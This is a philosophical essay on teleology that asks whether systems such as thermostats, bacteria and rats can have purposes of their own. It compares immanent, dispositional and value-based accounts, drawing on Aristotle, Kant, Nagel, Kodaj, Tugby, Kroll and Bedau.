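# Whether a System Can Have Purposes of Its Own: Immanent and Transcendent Accounts of Teleology

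## What it means for a purpose to be a system's own

Teleology, from the Greek *telos* (an end or goal), is directedness towards an end. The word also refers to explaining a thing by the end it serves. People often explain things this way, as when they say that the kettle is on because someone wants tea, or that the heart beats to move blood round the body. For Aristotle, such explanations belonged to the study of nature as much as to the study of human action. Early modern philosophers mostly rejected them in physics. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) collects some of the best-known dismissals. Descartes thought purposes useless to the physicist, Bacon compared the search for final causes (the ends for which things happen) to a virgin consecrated to God, who bears nothing, and Hobbes ridiculed the idea that a stone falls because it wants to be lower down.

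Biologists have never entirely stopped using the language of purpose. *The Most Inescapable Perspective* (Dieci, 2025) cites sentences from standard textbooks in which insulin and glucagon work together to keep blood glucose stable, and growing nerve fibres choose among their potential partners. Such sentences may describe something real about hormones and nerve cells, or they may only reflect the habits of the people who study them. This raises the more general question of whether anything has a purpose of its own or whether every purpose comes from outside.

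### A stone, a thermostat, a watch and a bacterium

In *Physics, Book II*, Aristotle grouped earth, fire, air and water with animals and plants as things that exist by nature, each with a source of motion and rest in itself. In the scholastic account that Hobbes mocked, a stone falls because down is where it belongs. A physicist now explains the fall using the masses of the stone and the Earth, without appealing to any purpose.

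A thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below the temperature set on its dial, and off when the room rises above it. If someone sets the dial to twenty degrees, we would ordinarily call twenty degrees the thermostat's goal. A goal is the state or activity that a system heads for, whether or not it gets there. The room may never reach twenty degrees on a freezing night with the windows open, but that is still the thermostat's goal.

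A watch tells the time, and each gear inside it has a function, which is what a part or trait is for within a larger system. A watch also has a standard, which is what we judge a system against when we say that it succeeds, fails or malfunctions. A watch that loses ten minutes a day is a bad watch, even though every gear in it moves as the laws of mechanics require.

A bacterium is a single cell, and many kinds swim towards sugar. Dieci, following the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, describes the cell as a network of processes that makes its own components. Those components keep rebuilding the network, including the membrane that separates the cell from its surroundings. No engineer assembled the bacterium, and it carries on whether or not anyone uses or watches it. If anything this simple has a purpose of its own, the bacterium looks like the best candidate.

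### Four demands

It seems reasonable to require four things of the bacterium before saying that it has a purpose of its own and not just something that resembles one.

A system with a purpose of its own must be able to fail to achieve it. Kodaj imagines a three-month-old foetus that dies in an accident unconnected with its own development. If it was growing for the sake of becoming a healthy baby, that was true all along, even though it never became one. Kodaj uses the case to argue against the idea that a goal is a future event that causes whatever leads up to it, since an event that never happens cannot cause anything. More generally, whatever having a purpose consists in must be present before the system reaches its end, so nobody can identify a purpose from the outcome alone.

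The purpose must also help to explain what the system does. Kreines (2020), in *Hegel*, takes an example from Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment*. The sea animals of the Arctic are full of oil, which benefits the people who live there, but Kant thought it "bold and arbitrary" to conclude that the animals are there because people can use them. In a watch, by contrast, a gear of a particular shape sits in a particular place because of how it moves the next gear and so helps the whole tell the time. Kreines concludes that the parts of any teleological system must be present because of their relations to the other parts or their roles in the whole.

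On Kreines's reading, Kant's example counts against the view that an explanation is whatever answers to the interests of the person asking. On that view, the oil really would explain the animals for an Arctic hunter. Kreines's Kant instead requires the "because" in an explanation to pick out something about the world that does not vary with anyone's interests. This is a substantial commitment, and a philosopher who regards purposes as a convenient way of talking about complicated things will not share it. But that philosopher has also given up on the idea in dispute, that purposes can belong to systems.

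A purpose also requires a standard that the system can fail to meet. Kodaj observes that there are no better or worse ways for an electron to repel other electrons. Similarly, a stone that lodges on a ledge has not reached the ground, but it has not done anything badly. If Kant's sea animals began to escape the hunters, the hunters would go hungry, but nobody would say that the animals were malfunctioning.

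Finally, the purpose must belong to the system rather than to a user or an observer. Suppose a thermostat's sensor drifts, so that it holds the room at seventeen degrees when the dial is set to twenty. The householder says it is broken, but it switches on below seventeen and off above seventeen as regularly as any other thermostat, and nothing in its wiring marks seventeen as the wrong temperature. Twenty is the right temperature because of the number on the dial and the intentions of whoever made and set the device. The thermostat can miss twenty degrees, its setting helps explain when the boiler comes on, and there is a standard by which it can go wrong, but that standard belongs to the householder.

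An observer can supply a system's purpose from outside, as a householder does for a thermostat. Dieci describes a position in the philosophy of biology on which the scientist stipulates a goal, such as stable conditions inside a cell, and treats an organelle or an enzyme as a means to it, though the underlying cycle of causes has no goal. If that is right, the bacterium no more has a purpose of its own than the thermostat does.

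For a purpose to be a system's own, there must be a standard by which the system succeeds or fails, and that standard must not depend on outside users or observers. Meeting both demands together is harder than meeting either alone. A stone's fall doesn't depend on users or observers, but it has no standard of success. A watch has a clear standard, but only because people want to know the time. The bacterium matters because it is the most plausible candidate among simple systems for having a standard of success that no one outside supplies.

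### Immanent and transcendent

An account of purpose is immanent if it places the source of a system's purpose in the system itself, and transcendent if it places the source outside. The outside source can be a god, but it can also be a watchmaker, a householder, a history of natural selection or a biologist with a theory. The related terms intrinsic and extrinsic describe purposes rather than accounts of them. A purpose is intrinsic when the system has it by its own nature or organisation, and extrinsic when the system has it only because someone uses, made or describes the system that way.

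Hans Jonas, the philosopher who wrote *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), used "immanent" and "transcendent" more narrowly. In a passage that Dieci quotes, immanent teleology is "a causal mode of nature itself", while transcendent teleology is the kind a creator might have exercised in designing the world. Jonas had a good reason to separate them, since a creator could arrange matter at the beginning so that blind mechanism would carry out the plan down to the last detail. Everything that happened would then have a purpose behind it, even though nothing in the world had purposes of its own.

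Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter*, define Jonas's immanent teleology in terms of aims that a living thing generates itself, in light of the interests, values or meanings that go with its form of life. They find two claims in it. The first is that an organism's parts produce each other and the whole, so the organism is the purpose of its own self-production. The second is that this purposiveness is somehow manifest to the organism, which therefore has a point of view and something like a concern for itself. None of the four demands requires a point of view, so a bacterium could meet them all without having an inner life. Someone who can't believe that a bacterium has concerns can still take its purposes seriously. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, build on Jonas and treat immanent teleology as a real feature of organisms, closely connected to the process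 by which a living thing establishes its own identity.

Jonas thought that science has not ruled out systems having purposes of their own. He argued that natural scientists exclude final causes as a rule of method, not as a finding of research. Hverven and Netland defend this argument but are careful not to overstate what it shows. A method that never looks for purposes cannot show that there are none, but this limit gives no reason to think that any exist.

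The contrast is much older than Jonas's terms for it. Aristotle held that plants and animals have an inner source of change that a bed or a coat, considered as a bed or a coat, lacks. He did not think that an inner end requires an inner planner. He called it absurd to deny that a purpose is present because we do not see the agent deliberating, since a craft does not deliberate either. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, he says, the wood would produce ships by nature. His best comparison for nature is a doctor who treats himself. Kant distinguished inner from external purposiveness. He held that inner purposiveness requires a whole to owe its form to its own parts and not to a designer, but he denied that we can know that anything meets this condition. Hegel thought that we can know this. He counted the distinction among Kant's greatest services to philosophy, and he ranked Aristotle's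 understanding of life far above the modern one, which was limited to external purposes.

Hegel also argued, in Kreines's summary, that purposes imposed from outside depend on purposes that a system has of its own. A plough is for planting crops because someone designed and built it for that. But whoever did so had to use means, beginning with hands, and Hegel held that hands can serve as means only because a living body is already a purposive system. If that body's purposes also came from outside, there would have to be a further agent with further means, and so on without end. So either there is a purpose that no one imposed, or there are no purposes at all, including ours. The weak point is the premise about means, since a hand might be usable without being for anything, as a fallen branch is usable as a lever. Even so, Hegel was right that we cannot reject inner purposes and just assume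 that external ones remain, because if a watch gets its purpose from the watchmaker, we can still ask where the watchmaker's purposes come from.

### Origin, ground and benefit

Disputes about inner and outer purposes often conflate three questions: where the purpose came from, what makes it the case now that the system has it, and whom it benefits. A watch doesn't help distinguish these questions because all three answers involve people. People made it, their intentions and practices make it a thing for telling the time, and they benefit from having it. In other cases, the three answers involve different things.

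The difference between the first two comes up when Kodaj sets aside purposes that consist wholly in God's plans for the world. One of his reviewers asked why, if God made natural things so that their own inner workings serve a divine purpose, that drive should be extrinsic to them. Kodaj grants the point and replies that teleology is intrinsic if directedness, or the capacity for it, is part of the thing's nature, even if a creator put it there. Plants may well meet this condition, though television sets do not. Kodaj still excludes the case Jonas had in mind, in which God arranges mechanical systems in a pattern that suits Him.

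Kodaj's point that an outside origin does not by itself prevent a purpose from being intrinsic seems right, and religious writers have used "immanent" in the same spirit. According to the article on teleology that New Advent hosts, God directs creatures to their ends through their own nature and not from outside, so the immediate principle of finality is immanent in every being, although the plan is God's. This leaves open what it takes for directedness to be part of a thing's nature, since a manufacturer could insist that showing programmes is the nature of a television. Kodaj later proposes that the thing must be disposed to reach its end from many starting points and despite obstacles, and that this disposition must not reduce to the properties of its parts or of anything else. Organisms would qualify if they have such dispositions, which he expects most physicalists to deny. His point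 about origins does not depend on this proposal.

Whether a purpose is a system's own is also a separate question from whether the system benefits. A honeybee that stings an intruder usually dies, while its colony gains. If the bee's behaviour has an end, that end might be the bee's own in every sense that matters and still do the bee no good. Nor does benefiting someone necessarily give a thing a purpose. Kant's Arctic hunters gain from the animals' oil, but that doesn't give the animals a purpose. Kant added that usefulness to someone could make a thing an end of nature only if the beneficiary's existence were already an end of nature, which would need separate support. The Arctic example doesn't refute the more serious proposal that a thing's *own* good could give it a purpose even though a stranger's advantage cannot.

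To ask what makes it the case that a system has a purpose is to ask about grounding, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another. Grounding differs from causing. The mint causes a British two-pound coin to be both round and worth two pounds, by shaping the metal and issuing the coin as money. But the coin is round in virtue of the shape of its metal, and it is worth two pounds in virtue of the law and of what people will accept in a shop. Both facts would remain if the mint were demolished. If the coin were withdrawn from circulation, it would still be round but would no longer be money. Two features of a thing can therefore have the same outside cause but different grounds, one in the thing itself and the other in its surroundings.

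On an immanent account, a bacterium's purpose is grounded in the bacterium itself, as a coin's roundness is grounded in the coin. Opponents of this account think the purpose is more like the coin's value, which depends on things outside the coin. Both sides can accept that the bacterium had external causes, as everything in nature does. Believing that God made the bacterium therefore doesn't settle which comparison is correct. Similarly, the fact that Plato and Aquinas looked to a good beyond the world is not enough to classify them under either account.

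The word "because" can express either grounding or causation, so the two are easy to confuse. Kodaj points out that philosophers connect grounding with such things as composition and constitution, whereas the link between the heart's beating and the circulation of the blood is plainly causal. The claim that a bacterium swims as it does because of its goal could mean either. The direction of explanation also matters, since an immanent account needs it to run both ways: something about the system has to ground the purpose, and the purpose has to help explain the system.

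The idea that a system's purpose comes from the system itself faces two challenges. If a system has its purpose in virtue of its own dispositions or organisation, the purpose seems to presuppose the facts it was supposed to explain. And if the system is also the source of the standard it has to meet, it seems able to release itself from that standard whenever it falls short, so nothing it did could count as failure.

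## Goals as dispositions

An immanent account has to locate a system's purpose in the system itself, and behaviour is the obvious place to look. A falcon that misses its prey turns and tries again, whereas a stone that lodges on a ledge stays there. Dispositional accounts start from this difference. They hold that to have a goal is to be disposed to reach or keep a certain state, whatever anyone intended. A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain circumstances, and a thing can have it even if those circumstances never arise, as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

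### Plasticity and persistence

The idea took its modern form in the 1940s and 1950s, when engineers were building machines that corrected their own course. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tied purposeful behaviour to negative feedback, in which signals from the effects of a machine's actions limit what it does next. The philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel looked for a description that covered both organisms and machines without using the word "goal". Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, follows Nagel in calling the result the system-property theory and identifies two central ideas in it.

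A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it responds to disturbances with changes that keep it on course. A hunting falcon is both, since it flies toward its prey from anywhere in the field and adjusts its flight if the prey moves or something gets in the way.

Nagel's analysis, as Tugby sets it out in *Teleology*, starts with a system and a state G that it is in or could be in. Each part whose condition makes a difference to G is given a variable, and changes in the surroundings have a separate variable. Some changes in one variable would take the system out of G if all the others stayed the same. The system is "directively organized" towards G if, when such a change happens, other parts change too, so that the system stays in G or soon starts to return to it. For instance, when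 a person's body starts to cool, shivering produces heat and the core temperature stays near 37 °C.

No system can compensate for everything, so the analysis always refers to a range of disturbances. Braithwaite and Nagel accepted that goal-directedness therefore comes in degrees, with a wider range making for a higher degree. Nagel also required G to be distinctive of the system, so that G helps to settle what kind of system it is. The core of the analysis fits into one conditional:

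*If the system were displaced from G, within a given range, it would change so as to return to G.*

This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if things were different. It describes only causes and effects, as Nagel wanted. He thought people could go on explaining things by their goals, but that such explanations differ from mechanical ones mainly in emphasizing the end of a process rather than its beginning. For Nagel, a part's function is what it contributes to the goal of the whole, so the function of shivering is to keep up body temperature.

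### A thermostat that holds 23 degrees

Suppose a manufacturer builds a thermostat to hold a room at 20 °C, but its sensor reads three degrees low. The thermostat runs the boiler whenever the sensor reads below 20 °C, so it heats the room to 23 °C.

The thermostat satisfies Nagel's analysis with 23 degrees as G, because it brings the room to 23 from many starting points and after many disturbances. If someone opens a window and the room falls to 21, the sensor reads 18, the boiler comes on, and the room climbs back to 23. If the room reaches 25 on a sunny afternoon, the sensor reads 22, the boiler stays off, and the room cools to 23. The thermostat fails the same test with 20 degrees as G, because whenever the room is at 20 the boiler heats it further. Judged by its dispositions, it is a sound 23-degree regulator, and it is faulty only by the manufacturer's standard. Nagel's requirement that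 G be distinctive strengthens this result. If the state that a system maintains helps to settle what kind of system it is, the manufacturer has made a good 23-degree thermostat rather than a bad 20-degree one.

Some defenders of the analysis were happy with this kind of result. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill people its designers never meant to harm, and concluded that a machine's goal can differ from what its designers intended. Tugby adds that grounding a machine's goal in a designer's intention would explain one kind of directedness by another, and so would not reduce directedness to anything else.

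A dispositional theorist might still want to say that the thermostat itself is faulty, not just that its maker is disappointed. The theorist could point out that the room would settle at 20 if someone fitted an accurate sensor, which is also a fact about what the device would do. But the room would settle at 15 if someone fitted a sensor that read five degrees high. Calling one of these changes a repair and the other damage already assumes that 20 is the right temperature.

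Another way to identify the goal is to look inside the device. The philosopher Frederick Adams proposed in 1979 that a feedback system contains a representation of its goal, and that in a thermostat the position of the dial can be that representation. The dial here points to 20, so 20 degrees may be the thermostat's own goal even though the room never settles there. But the dial's position only fixes which signal from the sensor will switch off the boiler. In this device that signal comes at 23 degrees, and the "20" printed beside the pointer has no effect on how the device works. Tugby reports a more general doubt, that a thermostat is too simple to represent anything *to itself*, even if people can read its dial.

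### A ball in a bowl

Critics have more often complained that the analysis implies that too many things have goals. A marble released anywhere in a round bowl rolls to the bottom, and it returns there after a nudge. A pendulum settles back to its lowest point after a gust of wind. Both look plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone thinks that either has a goal.

Nagel, following Sommerhoff, replied that the variables in a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that no law of nature fixes the value of one by the value of another at the same moment. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that keeps an engine's speed steady by controlling how much steam enters it. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread. Nobody can disconnect the force that displaces a marble from the force that restores it, because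 the laws of motion fix both. Requiring negative feedback would also rule out the marble.

Kodaj's shorter answer is that the marble isn't persistent. If someone puts barriers inside the bowl, the marble gets stuck behind one, whereas a rat in a maze finds another way to the food. But a marble with enough speed rolls over a low ridge, and a rat in a sealed box is as stuck as the marble, so the difference looks like one of degree. Tugby wonders why Braithwaite and Nagel, who already thought that directedness comes in degrees, shouldn't allow the marble a small amount of it. That seems more consistent. But a marble stuck behind a barrier hasn't done anything badly, so if marbles do have goals, a thing can have a goal without having a standard.

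### Goals that a system never reaches

In its original form, the analysis held that we learn a system is directed at an outcome by watching it reach that outcome by several routes. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called this a "trial and success" theory and objected that much behaviour aims at ends it never reaches. A machine with badly adjusted feedback may overshoot its target every time, and a homing missile may follow a decoy. Scientists may search for an element that does not exist, in which case there are no alternative routes to finding it and no signals can come back from it.

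An account of goals can drop the requirement that the system reach its goal, but then it becomes hard to say which goal the system has. Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also the goal of catching a bird. If having a goal is a matter of behaving in a certain way, and the behaviour fits several goals equally well, there seems to be no fact about which of them the cat has. Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who cried at night while his parents slept. The baby may have wanted milk, a game or a cuddle, and the crying alone doesn't show which.

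The counterfactual version covers the case where no mouse appears, since it can still be true that if one had appeared, the cat would have chased and caught it. But Scheffler pointed out that the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared, so the conditional yields too many goals. It can also yield too few. Suppose that as soon as a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would put down some salmon, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The conditional is then false, although the cat is crouching there to catch a mouse.

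Tugby noticed that philosophers have had the same trouble with dispositions in general. They tried, for instance, to define a fragile thing as one that would break if struck. C. B. Martin replied in 1994 with the case of a live wire connected to a machine that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire, so that no current would flow even though the wire is live. Martin called the machine a fink, and the salmon acts on the cat's goal in the same way. David Lewis then added the condition that the thing must keep the internal property its disposition depends on throughout the process.

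This solves the problem of finks, but other cases remain. A pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction above a certain mass, and boron rods prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation, without changing the uranium itself. Lewis himself imagined a polystyrene dish that isn't fragile but would break if struck, because the noise would irritate someone nearby so much that they would tear the dish apart. Tugby finds both kinds of problem in a bird of prey that Douglas Ehring described in 1984. The bird systematically misses its target, so it generally wounds its prey without killing it. Everything the bird does, and would do, suggests that its goal is to wound, though in Ehring's story its goal is to kill.

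Andrew Woodfield suggested, on Braithwaite's behalf, that the system would reach G if there were no obstacles. But nobody could list all the possible obstacles. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the conditional means only that the system would reach G unless something stopped it, which is true of every system and every outcome. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's proposal is more promising. They hold that a thing is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the possible cases. They include cases with finks and antidotes, but expect the ordinary cases to outweigh them.

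Tugby leaves open whether anyone will find a conditional that works. But he also worries about whether the cat would chase the mouse because it has the goal of catching one, or whether its having that goal consists in the fact that it would chase the mouse. A reductionist has to take the second view, and must then say what makes the conditional true without mentioning the cat's goals.

### Directedness as a basic feature

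After these failures, many philosophers came to think that dispositions, or powers, are real and irreducible features of things, and that conditionals hold because of them. Tugby proposes the same for goals. On his view, to be goal-directed is to have a particular kind of power, one that is plastic and persistent in roughly Nagel's sense. A power is directed at its manifestation even if the manifestation never occurs. For example, a match that nobody strikes still has the power to light. A missile that misses its target therefore presents no special difficulty for the account. Tugby admits that impossible goals might, because someone can try for years to do something impossible, and it is not clear that anything has a power to do the impossible.

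This leaves open what it is for a power to be directed at something. Kroll (2017), in *Teleological Dispositions*, takes directedness towards an end as basic. On his view, a vase's disposition to break when struck is a state directed at the end that it breaks when struck. Kroll argues for this partly by attacking the alternatives, including Manley and Wasserman's conditional account. His counterexample is the processor in his computer, which is disposed to overheat when it runs many processes. Anyone clever enough to design such a processor would also know to cool it, so in nearly all the relevant cases it does not overheat. It still has the disposition, which is why it needs a fan. Manley and Wasserman have considered giving some cases more weight than others, but Kroll, following another critic, doubts that this improves on an appeal to "normal" conditions. They stand by their account and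 reject his basic directedness.

Kroll's positive argument is that directedness explains what an interruption is. He holds that once something activates a disposition, either the result follows immediately or a process begins that is directed at the result and would reach it if uninterrupted. If the process had no end, we could define an interruption only as whatever prevented the result, and the claim would be as empty as Woodfield's proviso about obstacles. A process with an end has a stage it reaches unless something interferes, so we can say what counts as interference.

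In *Indirect Directness*, McKitrick (2017) questions what Kroll means by activation. If a vase wrapped in bubble wrap survives a fall, Kroll says that the fall did not activate the vase's disposition to break. But if the only evidence of activation is that the vase breaks or begins to break, Kroll's principle is true by stipulation. We would also still want to know why only some falls activate the disposition, and the answer would probably involve the normal or ideal conditions that Kroll criticised others for using.

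McKitrick's other main objection is that Kroll finds too much directedness. A puddle is disposed to freeze in the cold, to evaporate in the heat, to dissolve salt, and to do many other things. On Kroll's account it is directed at all these ends at once, though it could not realise most of them together. Kroll can probably accept this, since he says that the directedness he means "outstrips talk of goals, purposes, design, and function", and he finds it even in the expansion of the universe. But then he hasn't explained what it is to have a purpose. If a puddle is as much directed at freezing as a bacterium is at sugar, we still need to know what the bacterium has that the puddle lacks.

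The philosopher Robert Koons uses the language of function and claims that all causal powers are inherently teleological. In a passage that Kodaj quotes, he says that to have the power to produce an effect in certain circumstances is to have that transition "as one of one's natural functions". (Thomists hold a similar view and trace the directedness to God.) Kodaj objects that an electron has the power to repel other electrons but does not produce its electric field for the sake of repelling them. Koons's defenders could reply that ends are more common in nature than people used to think. Kodaj grants that one can use the word "teleology" this way, just as one can use "leg" so that dogs have five legs. That is a little unfair to Koons, who is making a claim about nature and not just choosing a word. But if repelling other electrons is one of an electron's functions, no electron could perform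 it badly, whereas hearts and watches can perform their functions badly.

### The Moon Stone and the rat

Another approach concerns the path a thing takes to its end. In work from 2006 that Kodaj discusses, John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan imagined a stone that seeks the centre of the Earth. It "chooses" the best available path, meaning only that it is disposed to move that way. Hawthorne and Nolan required only that, for some period after each moment, the best path takes the stone towards its end faster than any other available path would. They did not define the best path as the one that reaches the centre soonest, because a stone falling down a well would then swerve round a bucket in its way, which stones don't do. Under their requirement, the stone falls into the bucket, because a detour would begin with a sideways movement.

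Kodaj's counterexample is the Moon Stone. Every five seconds it jumps instantaneously towards the Moon, covering 99.9 per cent of the remaining distance, or all of it once no more than a kilometre remains. Between jumps it moves towards the centre of the Earth just as Hawthorne and Nolan's stone does, and so meets their condition for being directed there. Yet three jumps take it from the Earth to the Moon in fifteen seconds, and if it has a goal, the goal is surely the Moon. One of Kodaj's reviewers complained that such a stone is physically impossible. But real stones don't obey Hawthorne and Nolan's rule either, and if the rule is meant as an account of what directedness is, it should also hold for stones that don't exist in nature.

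Kodaj also points out that speed has little to do with most goals. A king who wants to conquer Prussia, for example, may win more decisively by waiting. The stone also cannot fall short of the standard that the idea of a *best* path seems to introduce, because it is always disposed to take the best path available.

Kodaj's own definition builds on Braithwaite. A hungry rat in a maze with food at the centre finds the food from any entrance, and if we block one passage, it takes another. Kodaj generalises that a thing's goal is to reach G if and only if it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach G. A reductionist can accept this definition. Kodaj then adds the condition that the disposition must be irreducible, which gives what he calls "spooky" teleology, the kind that modern science allegedly eradicated.

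Kodaj considers several objections. Woodfield had argued that any disposition looks plastic if we describe the starting points finely enough. A defective rat that finds the food from only one entrance will also find it from that entrance with one molecule out of place, which gives us two starting points. Kodaj replies that we have to describe the starting points and the end at the same level of detail. Scheffler objects that if the rat always defecates after feeding, its behaviour is as plastic and persistent with respect to defecating as to feeding. Kodaj answers that an experimenter could prevent one without preventing the other. This answer does not work for things that must accompany feeding, such as the rat's heartbeat. Kodaj sets these aside as background conditions, present whatever the rat does. He concedes that the precise solution is far from obvious, but thinks every theory of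 dispositions has the same problem.

The irreducibility condition also gives the goal something to explain. Suppose that the rat's disposition does not reduce to anything else. It covers what the rat would do from different entrances and past different obstacles, and these behaviours have nothing in common except where they end. Kodaj argues that the goal then makes them a single disposition, and in this sense grounds the behaviour that occurs for its sake, though this argument faces a charge of circularity. Real rats may not have such a disposition, since what they do may well reduce to the workings of their noses, brains and legs.

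### Failure without malfunction

Dispositional accounts explain well how a goal can belong to the system itself. A thermostat assembled by accident in a scrapyard would keep a room at 23 degrees as reliably as one from a factory, whatever anyone thought of it. Most of these accounts also allow for a system that fails to reach its goal. The version that relies on observed success does not, and the counterfactual version does only if someone can find the right conditional.

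They disagree more about explanation. If Nagel is right, the mechanism explains the process, and mentioning the goal only draws attention to where the process ends. On Hawthorne and Nolan's model, the end would help to explain the stone's path if any stone moved that way. Tugby, Kroll and Koons let directedness explain what a thing does, as Kodaj does for irreducible dispositions, but they have to accept a kind of property that reductionists hoped to do without.

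None of these accounts gives a standard by which the system as a whole could malfunction. Circumstances can keep a system from its goal without the system being defective. A room may stay cold on a freezing night even though its thermostat is working properly. A defect, however, usually changes a system's dispositions, and on a dispositional account its goal then changes or disappears too. A thermostat with a burnt-out switch no longer returns the room to any temperature, so it has no goal and isn't failing to do anything.

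We can reasonably describe a failure as a blocked power when the interference comes from outside the system, as in Tugby's version of the story about Ehring's bird, in which strange shadows confuse the bird. When the interference is part of the system, we could say that the miscalibrated thermostat has a power directed at 20 degrees that its sensor blocks, and that the bird has a power to kill that its poor aim blocks, but we could as easily say that the bird has a power to wound and that nothing blocks it. Two thermostats could be alike in every detail even though one comes from a firm that wanted 20 degrees and got the sensor wrong, and the other from a firm that wanted 23 degrees and misprinted the dial. If their powers depend only on what they are like in themselves, they have the same powers, but only one of them has a faulty sensor.

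A dispositional theorist can explain some mistakes as departures from a system's wider disposition. A rat that runs to the wrong corner, finds nothing there and searches until it reaches the food has made a mistake in this sense. Similarly, if a weak kidney leaves the muscles and skin to do more to regulate the body's water, we can say that the kidney contributes less than it could to something the body still maintains. But both judgments depend on the whole system still tending towards the right end. If the whole system tends towards the wrong end, there is no wider disposition against which to count this as a mistake. Judged only by its dispositions, a bacterium that swam steadily away from sugar, round every obstacle, would be succeeding at avoiding sugar. To say that something had gone wrong with it, we would have to appeal to something besides its dispositions, most naturally the fact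 that it will starve.

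## Goals as what is good for the system

Axiological accounts hold that having a goal consists at least partly in the end's being good, usually good for the system. Starving is bad for a bacterium, for example, and on these accounts such facts are part of what it is to have a goal.

A system's tendency to reach a state does not seem enough to make that state its goal. A horse will die whatever it eats and wherever it lives, and if a vet cures one illness, it will die later of something else. Horses therefore reach death from many starting points and despite many obstacles, but nobody supposes that a horse lives in order to die. Aristotle made a similar point in the *Physics* about a poet who had called a man's death the goal for which he was born. Aristotle thought this absurd because the last stage of a process is its goal only if it is also the best.

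Saying that something is malfunctioning also involves evaluating it. A cardiologist who says that a heart valve is failing means more than that some blood flows backwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), most accounts of biological function are meant to preserve the difference between functioning and malfunctioning, and to separate functions from lucky benefits, such as noses holding up glasses. The miscalibrated thermostat's dispositions could not determine whether it was faulty.

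### Pendulums, marbles and benefit

In *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), the philosopher Mark Bedau argues for adding value to the account of goal-directedness. He starts from equilibrium systems such as the marble in the bowl, and shows that a pendulum can be made to satisfy each version of Nagel's requirement of independent variables. If the bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature, two independent variables govern the swing. If Nagel's defenders require two independent *restoring* forces, a magnet under a steel bob supplies the second. Requiring the forces to work together as well would exclude one of the defenders' own standard examples, the system that keeps the concentration of water in a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, but each responds only to the concentration in the blood, so they are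 no more coordinated than gravity and a magnet.

Nagel later proposed that the system's own structure must bring the disturbing and restoring forces into balance, so that the balance is lost when someone takes the system apart. Bedau replies that a marble in a bowl meets this condition, because the bowl balances the forces only while it has sides, and the marble no longer returns if someone smashes it. He also doesn't think it helps to require complicated causes. He argues that a system could be very complicated and still have no goal, even if one pendulum hung from another, a distant waterfall powered the magnet, and the temperature of the rubber band depended on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

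Bedau says only in passing that requirements about a system's internal mechanism, such as negative feedback, are no more successful, but the Earth's climate seems to support the claim. Over very long periods, a warmer climate speeds up the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet. This is negative feedback, yet few people would say that the Earth has the goal of staying cool.

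Bedau himself thinks the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl is of no value to anything. He tests this with two cases in which the marble behaves the same way but something benefits. In one, a creature keeps its balance using an organ built like a marble in a bowl. In the other, people place a marble in a bowl on a surface to measure how steady the surface is. The organ and the instrument both have functions and belong to goal-directed systems. Bedau denies that the complexity of the creature or the people explains this, because a solar system with many planets, moons and comets can also contain a simple equilibrium system without anything in it having a goal.

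That answer isn't conclusive, since creatures differ from solar systems in many ways besides being able to benefit. The organ and the instrument still differ in whom they benefit, because the organ is good for the creature that contains it, while the instrument is good for a person who uses it. Both have a purpose because of their value, but whether that purpose is the system's own depends on whose good it is.

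Bedau treats value only as a necessary condition for having a purpose, and he qualifies even that claim, because people can give something a purpose by wrongly believing it will benefit them. For example, a quack cold remedy has the purpose of curing colds even though it doesn't work.

### From a good effect to an explanation

A good effect is not sufficient for teleology, since noses hold up glasses but do not exist for that purpose. In "Where's the Good in Teleology?", also from 1992, Bedau distinguishes grades of teleology by how far value enters into them. At the lowest grade, something has a good effect. At the highest, it occurs *because* the effect is good. Between these we can place things that occur because of an effect that happens to be good, although its goodness does not help explain why they occur.

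Rain that waters a field has a good effect but does not fall because of it. A heart ranks higher because its beating carries oxygen to its own muscle, an effect that is good for the animal and also helps to explain why the heart goes on beating. The clearest example of the highest grade is a woman who goes for a walk because it will do her good, though strictly speaking her belief that it will do her good explains the walk.

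Without the good, the middle case would resemble an analysis that the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s, on which a thing has a function whenever it is there because of what it does. Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, quotes Bedau's reply to this kind of analysis, which uses an example Bedau credits to Robert Van Gulick. A stick floating down a stream lodges against a rock, and the backwash it creates holds it there. The stick creates the backwash partly because doing so keeps it in place, but not *in order to* stay in place.

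Bedau makes a similar point about natural selection with a population of crystals in a world without life. The layers of a growing crystal can repeat the flaws of the layers beneath, and when the crystal breaks, its pieces can seed new crystals. If some flaws lead to more pieces and more seeding, crystals with those flaws will become more common. These crystals undergo selection, but Bedau holds that nothing in their world has a function, and he concludes that selection is not sufficient for functions. On an axiological account, nothing there has a function because nothing there can be better or worse off.

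A defender of selection can either accept that the crystals have functions or restrict functions to parts of living things. The restriction excludes the crystals but needs justification, and an obvious candidate is that living things can benefit. However, Nguyen notes that Bedau later defended a view of life on which crystals count as alive. On that view, the crystals' world is not lifeless, and Bedau's example would have to rest directly on the claim that nothing is good for a crystal.

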